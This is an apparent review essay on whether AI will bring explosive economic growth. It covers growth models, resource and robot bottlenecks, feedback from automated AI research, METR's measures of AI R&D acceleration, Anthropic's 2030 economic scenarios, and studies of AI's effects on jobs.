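Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all suggested that AI's greatest benefits will come through science. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary work would add more value. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, or 0.4 with public research included, while more capital per worker accounted for about half of the growth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI that could do both research and ordinary jobs would add more by doing the ordinary jobs.

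This accounting probably understates the contribution of research, because firms buy much of their new capital to make use of new ideas. Epoch AI replies that even if research drove all growth in total factor productivity, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour.

Epoch AI also thinks that a machine able to replace a researcher could replace most other workers. It judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require just abstract reasoning. Those six include only one of the five most important tasks, and the most important is handling toxic materials safely. By the time AI could do the whole job, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine, so people would see several waves of job losses before growth took off.

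Events have since partly gone the other way. AI has advanced further in mathematics than in shop work, though mathematics is unusual in needing no laboratory. Epoch AI's argument would fail if AI could speed up its own development enough to overcome the remaining obstacles.

### Growth and wages in Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter in the NBER book, Restrepo (2025) works out where a fully automated economy would end up. He assumes that any job can be done with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work by controlling machines, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

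Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Output can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, could stay at its present quantity while the rest of the economy grew. In his model, companies eventually automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows as fast as computing power. By his figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growth at that rate would be close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. If companies automate science as well, growth is faster still, but it doesn't explode as long as computing power grows at a constant rate.

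People still earn wages in this economy because their work saves scarce computing power. But if the computing power needed to do an accountant's work costs $20,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and the labour share of national income falls towards zero. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be higher than in an economy without AGI, provided computing power and people are the only scarce inputs. This is because workers who earned less alongside AI could, as a group, go back to producing without it and earn what they had earned before.

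Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure in *Discussion*, a reply published with the chapter. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no automation, so it doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are today, when machines already do much of the work.

The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If companies know how to automate a job but lack the computing power, total wages rise gradually as they build more. If they have plenty of computing power and are waiting for better AI, a breakthrough can cut wages in an occupation almost at once, regardless of what happens to GDP.

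Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, but Thompson and colleagues think it could slow. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. Better algorithms have helped more than better chips. Between 2014 and 2023 they were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, while hardware efficiency improved 45-fold. If both kinds of progress stopped, doubling computing power would mean spending twice as much on it. Growth would then depend again on saving and on the cost of machines.

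### Robots and physical work

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would matter and how fast automation would go. The models of 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how large each obstacle would have to be.

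Physical work is the most immediate constraint. Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that AI without a body can do every human task, though Epoch AI acknowledges that in practice it would probably need robots and other equipment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models production as needing both thinking and physical action. Even when AI does all the thinking in this model, long-run output can grow no faster than the stock of physical machines, including computers and robots. A shortage of robots could temporarily raise manual workers' pay while office workers lost out.

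Factories can fix a shortage of robots, unlike a shortage of people. How long that takes depends on what robots cost and how much of the supply chain they can run, from mines to assembly lines. Trammell and Korinek looked at data up to 2025 on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little sign of machines multiplying in this way.

Growth could speed up even if machines couldn't do everything. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines make all the machines but people are still needed to produce what consumers buy. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 20% a year and capital earns a third of the income from consumer goods. Consumption then grows by about 7% a year with the same number of workers. This works only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in consumer industries is at least one. Below that, the shortage of people limits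 consumption, however many machines there are.

### Energy, land and minerals

Nobody can build more land, and an economy of machines would still need energy and metals. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that the share is not noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5%, long-run growth with a constant population would be:

growth = TFP growth ÷ share of income earned by inputs that nobody can build

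Labour earns about two thirds of income today and, unlike machines, can't be built, so total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1% a year gives output growth of about 1.5% a year. If machines replaced labour, resources would be the only input that couldn't be built, and the same TFP growth would give output growth of 20% a year.

That 20% is a very long-run figure. With the saving and depreciation rates used above, an economy that starts with $3 of capital for every $1 of output would take about 80 years to reach 10% growth. A resource share of 5% allows explosive growth but doesn't make it quick. For the next few decades, the cost of machines matters more than the resource share.

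The calculation also assumes that resources' share of income stays small. If machines can't make up for scarce energy or metals, companies bid up the price of resources as machines multiply, and growth slows to the rate at which engineers learn to use resources more efficiently. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are well below one over short periods but rise significantly over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before scarce resources slow it.

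Limits on physical resources need not prevent such a period. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. If energy use rose by 20% a year along with output, it would equal 1% of that sunlight in about 21 years and all of it in about 47. So energy limits would end explosive growth within a lifetime, but they could still allow a few decades of it. Thompson and colleagues worry about rare earth minerals, which electronics depend on. Trammell and Korinek reply that these metals are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so with enough energy companies could keep mining and refining them.

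A more practical question is how quickly companies can build power stations, grids and mines. GATE assumes that rapid expansion costs more, but it doesn't explicitly model the electricity supply. The GATE paper says that doing so could change the results substantially.

### Laws that keep people in the work

Governments could reserve some jobs for people, and GATE gives lawyers and judges as examples. But with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automating all but a tenth of the economy would still multiply output by ten. To keep growth at ordinary rates, governments would have to protect a large part of the economy or slow the construction of factories, data centres and power stations. Slowing construction seems more likely, since many of these projects already need permits.

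Delaying automation would also be expensive. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, AI raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. A developing country that gets the same boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had. He isn't writing about regulation, but a government that held back automation for ten years would face roughly the same loss. It would come under enormous pressure to relax its rules as its neighbours grew. So regulation is a good reason to expect some countries to start late, but it could prevent explosive growth from happening anywhere only if nearly all the large economies kept similar limits.

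### Work that people want from people

Some customers may want a person even when a machine is just as good. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value partly because a human being is struggling to win. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, the arts and religious services.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist. He treats the human touch as making a job costlier to automate. Some work may then stay with people, but if that work is supplementary, it need not limit growth in the rest of the economy.

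The disagreement is partly about how people would spend a much larger income. If they were content with about as much human service as they get now, human service would be supplementary. If they kept wanting more of it and were willing to pay ever higher prices, it would be a bottleneck, and growth would slow as Coyle expects. Thompson and colleagues cite ample evidence that people spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. But when that evidence was gathered, these services needed people, so it can't show whether patients, for example, wanted human nurses or just better health.

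### What a believer in a platform shift must deny

If AI is only a platform shift, at least one premise of the argument for explosive growth must be false, or must stay false for a long time:

- AI and robots will be able to do nearly all the work that production needs.
- The machines will be cheap enough to repay their cost within a year or two, or people will save far more than they do now.
- Companies will be able to get the energy, materials and permits to build machines quickly.
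- Machines will be able to supply most of what people want more of as they get richer.

The second assumption, that robots will become cheap, is the easiest to doubt, because nobody knows what a general-purpose robot and everything that supports it will cost. But rejecting it rules out only explosive growth. If AI did all computer work and robots never became cheap, output could still rise by about half at an elasticity of 0.5. Spread over 15 years, that would add 2.7 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the American rate. Someone who expects ordinary growth also has to believe that AI will fall well short of doing all computer work, or that firms will take decades to hand that work to AI.

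Evans's forecast covers 10 or 15 years. With slow adoption, he could be right about those years even if every premise on the list later proved true.

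## If AI automates AI research

Most people who expect an economic break within years rather than decades rely on a single argument, that AI will soon do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

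Computing already has this kind of feedback. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into better computers. But chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep improving chips at a steady rate. AI research could be different because a better AI is also a better researcher, and companies can copy it.

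### The feedback equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that most models of the loop share:

improvement in A per year = k × A^p

Here k is a constant, and p measures how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. If p is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If p is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about ten and a half, and each later doubling is about 13% shorter than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2, so A would become infinite in under eight years. If p is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

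| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for A to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 6 years |

Two opposing effects determine p:

p = 1 + effect of extra researchers − effect of harder ideas

When A doubles, the same chips supply twice as much AI labour. The speed of progress less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose it rises by 74%, an effect of 0.8. Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose that after A doubles, the same labour would improve it 34% more slowly in percentage terms, an effect of 0.6. Then p is 1.2, and progress becomes 15% faster with every doubling (1.74 × 0.66). If the effects were 0.7 and 0.9 instead, p would be 0.8.

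Nobody expects A to become infinite. Ord argues that the time needed to design, train and test a new model and put it to work would prevent it. In the p = 1.2 case, A is doubling every six months within four years, and every month after about seven. If each new generation of AI takes at least, say, three months, each can still bring a larger gain than the last, but the gains can't arrive more often than every three months. Progress could then outpace any steady exponential without A becoming infinite. A might also approach some upper limit and level off.

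### From better AI to a growing economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

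Automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough to cause explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in making ordinary goods, because chip research has suffered much less from diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

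Some of this model's inputs come from data. Economists measure labour's share of income, and earlier studies estimated how fast research runs into diminishing returns. One study found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. But Davidson and colleagues assume the automation itself, so the six years start when AI has taken over software research, whenever that is.

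The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 13% of the economy's tasks free would raise output by only about 32%, before any effect on research, even if everyone who did them moved to other work. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. An economy just past the threshold might take many decades to get there. Korinek, one of the four economists, has since joined Anthropic.

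### What AI agents can do alone

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how close AI is to doing AI research. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people took, at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months.

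The human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks with answers that METR can check. When METR added tasks that need judgement, the models did badly. METR's staff found none of the models' new tests of AI useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

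AI companies' own records suggest much shorter horizons in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

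But OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too. In March they completed only 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

Whole research projects are harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had $3,000 of AI use, chips for experiments, web access and six days to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

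The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up, and they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

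Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to others. Still, poor data and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence are flaws whatever a grader's taste. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the test mainly shows that in the summer of 2026 AI models were good at engineering but did not yet have good research judgement.

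### How much faster AI companies are moving

AI can speed up research long before it can run a project alone. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on its index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

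METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant.

METR accepts free use of AI models from the companies it studies but no payment, so its estimate is more credible than a company's own. Outsiders can't check it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also warned that the benchmarks cover easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. It thought the true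 speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require research labour to speed up about ten times, Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas also run out sooner.

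In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup from AI at about 12 times. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and people have misjudged their speedup before. Programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't amount to an explosion, which requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. If AI doubled the pace once and the pace then stayed there, Anthropic would make twenty years of progress in ten.

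Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI progress had begun to accelerate by itself. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, but they think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

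### Chips, money and harder ideas

AI companies use chips to test ideas as well as to run AI. If the number of chips stays fixed, ten times as much thinking doesn't allow ten times as many experiments. If thinking and experiments combined the way design and sewing do in the clothing company, even unlimited thinking would only double the speed of research.

Cotra's estimate that methods are improving two to three times as fast is already at or above that limit. So either better thinking can replace experiments more easily than the example assumes, perhaps because researchers waste less computing power on bad ideas, or AI has contributed less than METR believes. OpenAI's researchers seem to find thinking and experiments fairly interchangeable. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months, though the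 choice was hypothetical.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows diminishing returns. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% improvement now takes roughly $2,500 of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and AI was cheaper than people only for budgets of up to about $3,300. The models started from a record that people had already improved dozens of times. If AI speeds up AI research, it will also use up the easy ideas sooner.

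Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI has to improve in two ways to overcome this. It has to become able to do more kinds of research task, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher can't do the tasks that are beyond all of them. It also has to use less compute, so that the same chips can support more AI researchers, because even an AI that could do every task would achieve little if the company could run only a few copies.

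Tadepalli estimates separate returns for improvements in ability and efficiency, and progress accelerates by itself only if both returns are above one. The estimate for ability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons, and the estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. The model leaves out the chips that companies need for training and experiments, so the odds of acceleration would be lower if chips ran short.

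The research group Forethought reached a similar figure by argument rather than simulation. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips. The feedback loops most likely to sustain an acceleration therefore depend on laboratories and factories, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

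Companies or governments could also slow the loop deliberately, which is easier than slowing the spread of software because only a few companies train the most advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI's abilities so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump did not. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thinks it already has.

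### Research in other fields

Most of the research that raises incomes is about things other than AI. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in any field using three quantities: the share of tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Small improvements in AI then have a simple effect:

gain in the speed of research ≈ machines' share of research spending × improvement in the machines

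If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, including AI, making them 10% better speeds up its research by about 2%. Machines' share of spending can't exceed the share of tasks they can do. It also shrinks as they improve, because the laboratory can spend less on them and more on the work that only people can do.

The speedup from better machines is therefore limited. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good machines that did half of a field's research tasks would make progress four times as fast as it would be without machines. If they did 90% of the tasks, progress would be a hundred times as fast. AI research could get closer to a hundredfold speedup than most fields because nearly all of it happens on computers.

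Faster research raises output only once its results reach production. A new alloy, for example, needs a plant to make it. Jones notes that research is only about 3% of the economy, and warns of "double bottlenecks" that would further limit AI's overall effect.

### Fast laboratories and slow customers

AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code for training models, from the "broad" ones that other industries need. Kapoor and colleagues see a gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. If that gap persisted, very rapid progress in AI laboratories might produce remarkable software and mathematics but help a school or a building firm only modestly.

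If the improvement were broad, the size of the gain would matter as much as the speed of adoption. If firms adopted AI evenly over twenty years and each doubled its output, growth would rise by the 3.5 percentage points a year calculated earlier. If each firm's output rose tenfold instead, growth would rise by about 12 points a year, so slow adoption alone would not keep growth ordinary.

But a tenfold gain for the average firm would require far more than excellent software. A builder would need robots that could lay pipes and hang doors, and a care home would need machines that could lift and wash residents. An intelligence explosion might produce designs for such machines within months, but companies would still have to build and test the machines and persuade customers to accept them.

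## Jobs, income shares and power

A machine that could lift and wash care home residents would add to GDP. It would also change who works in the home, who collects the fees and who keeps the residents company, which GDP growth does not measure.

AI would reshape society if it greatly changed who has work, who receives income, who holds power, or how people learn and deal with one another. Any of these can change while economic growth stays ordinary. The share of American women aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one rose from about a third in the late 1940s to about three quarters in the late 1990s. Marriage, schooling and politics changed too, yet GDP per person kept growing at close to its trend of 2% a year.

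Work and income are fairly easy to measure. Statisticians count how many people have jobs and in which occupations, and they publish the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Power is harder to measure, but we can ask whether the people who run companies and governments need everyone else's cooperation, and whether everyone else can remove them. We can track changes in how people learn and relate to one another through, for example, literacy rates and how couples meet. Women's employment rose over two generations, too gradually to count as a discontinuity.

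### Printing and the smartphone

Printing is only about 0.5% of British GDP today, but it helped to split the Catholic Church. Martin Luther published his criticisms in 1517, about 65 years after Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type, and within a few years printers had spread his pamphlets across the German lands. Jan Hus had attacked some of the same practices a century earlier, but his supporters had to copy his writings by hand, and his movement stayed largely within Bohemia.

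The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600, after allowing for the kinds of city that attracted printers. But the press wasn't the only cause of the Reformation. Paris and Venice were among Europe's largest printing centres and both stayed Catholic, and Luther survived partly because a German prince protected him.

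Mass literacy took much longer. Around 1800, about half the people who married in England still couldn't sign their names in the register. So printing contributed to a religious upheaval within a generation and to mass literacy over four centuries. But English output per person hardly grew in the hundred years after Luther.

Smartphones and social media also changed private life during a period of ordinary economic growth. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 39% of heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online, up from 22% in 2009.

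Social media's effects on mental health and politics are less certain, because almost everybody adopted it at about the same time. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,700 American Facebook users, paying some of them to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left gained about an hour a day, felt slightly better and held somewhat less polarised views, but knew less about the news. The experiment measured what happens when one person leaves while their friends stay, so it didn't measure the effect on a school or an electorate that joins all at once.

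Someone can therefore accept Evans's whole forecast for AI, including ordinary growth, and still expect AI to change courtship, schooling and politics. The smartphone is a poorer guide to AI's effects on jobs and income, because it left most people in recognisable jobs, whereas AI can do some of the work people are paid to do.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September 2026, is the most detailed attempt to quantify that possibility. It models the American economy up to 2030 and divides workers into two groups. In the model, AI can take over or speed up the tasks of knowledge workers (managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff), who make up 62% of the workforce. AI doesn't affect the work of the rest, such as electricians and cooks, because the model includes no advances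 in robots.

Each scenario specifies how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work and how much it saves each time. In the scenario that Korinek and colleagues call "substantial", AI can do 30% of the tasks that people do, and people use it 40% of the time, so it does 12% of the work. The saving is 0.45 in logarithms, which means the cost of each task falls by about 36%. The gain in total factor productivity then follows from the theorem Acemoglu used:

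0.6 (labour's share of income) × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

GDP rises by more than that, 8.3%, mostly because companies respond by investing in more machinery.

In the model's substantial scenario, AI takes over three quarters of the tasks it affects and helps people with the rest. One new task for knowledge workers appears for every four that AI takes over. Some knowledge workers still lose their jobs and have to look for work in other occupations, which is slow because an accountant, for example, can't immediately become an electrician. Their wages also adjust slowly, so employers at first cut jobs rather than wages.

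| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
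| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, growth more than doubles and unemployment hardly changes, but the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, the labour share is 45% rather than about 60%, but the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly the same, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

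In the extreme scenario, the results depend heavily on how quickly knowledge workers' pay adjusts and how easily companies can add machinery. If pay adjusted immediately, it would fall 42% below its path without AI, but hardly anyone would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would hold up, but 24% of knowledge workers would be out of work. The average wage would be 9% lower than without AI if companies found it hard to add machinery, and 30% higher if they could add any amount at today's cost.

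Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and think that none can be ruled out yet. The model belongs to a company that sells AI and benefits when people expect large effects, although 18% unemployment among knowledge workers is not an obvious selling point. A bigger limitation is that the amount of work AI does by 2030 is an input to the model. The extreme scenario assumes that AI does 30% of all work by then, and anyone who doubts this has no reason to expect the scenario's other results.

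Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink, since cheaper work can attract more customers. Some took the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. The paper's model also has no recessions, so people who lose their jobs can't cause further layoffs by spending less. Unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore exceed 12%.

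Brown (2026) points out in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the labour share reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, well below the model's starting value of 60%. Economists measure the labour share in several ways, so the size of the fall in each scenario is more informative than the level.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The typical answers gave results close to the substantial scenario. But opinions varied widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time.

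### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment has changed much less than in the extreme scenario, except perhaps among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers between them. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

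Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%, which people still quote. That figure came from a different calculation that compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firms. The newer method gives a gap of 15% in July 2025, which widened by about four percentage points over the next year.

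Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by 6%. The firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. Pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience, and new graduates have little experience.

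The evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues doesn't establish that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed groups. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, and graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms it fell from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reply that AI may itself be causing graduates' difficulties, if language models are best at the knowledge universities teach. Their data can't separate these explanations.

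The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before the chatbot's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the most exposed jobs gained 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 came after late 2022 and can't be explained as a return to normal.

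The most serious doubt is whether ADP's customers represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In a summary of the revision in *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of the difference to education, health care and public administration. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar had earlier found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in another government survey. However, Census Bureau records show a pattern by age and industry similar to ADP's.

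### Firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that employment grew faster at firms that spent heavily on AI. The study covered 21,559 American firms. It used payments through Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to measure when each firm started buying AI and how much it bought. It measured employment from online professional profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs.

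A firm counted as adopting AI once it had spent at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased their headcount by 10.2% over the following two years, compared with similar firms that would become heavy spenders but hadn't started yet. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12%. Adopters that spent less showed no detectable change.

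Firms that spent heavily on AI may have been about to grow anyway. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than other firms before they bought AI. Comparing them with later adopters removes some of this bias, but a company might well buy AI when it expects to expand. The gains are also concentrated in the information sector, which includes software and media. Some of the new jobs may have come at the expense of rival firms, so the result doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall.

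The Stanford and Ramp results can both be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations while Kharazian and colleagues compare firms. "Entry-level" in the Ramp study also means a junior job title rather than a worker under 26. A successful software company could hire more junior staff in the same year that banks and insurers cancelled their graduate schemes.

National studies have mostly found that AI has had little effect on jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution concluded that generative AI had disrupted American jobs no more than earlier technologies had, according to the Financial Times' *AI is not killing jobs, US study finds*. The safety report does describe narrower effects. On one online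 freelance marketplace, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and British firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

Employers don't expect much change soon either. The 734 executives surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Large companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, and small ones to add technical staff.

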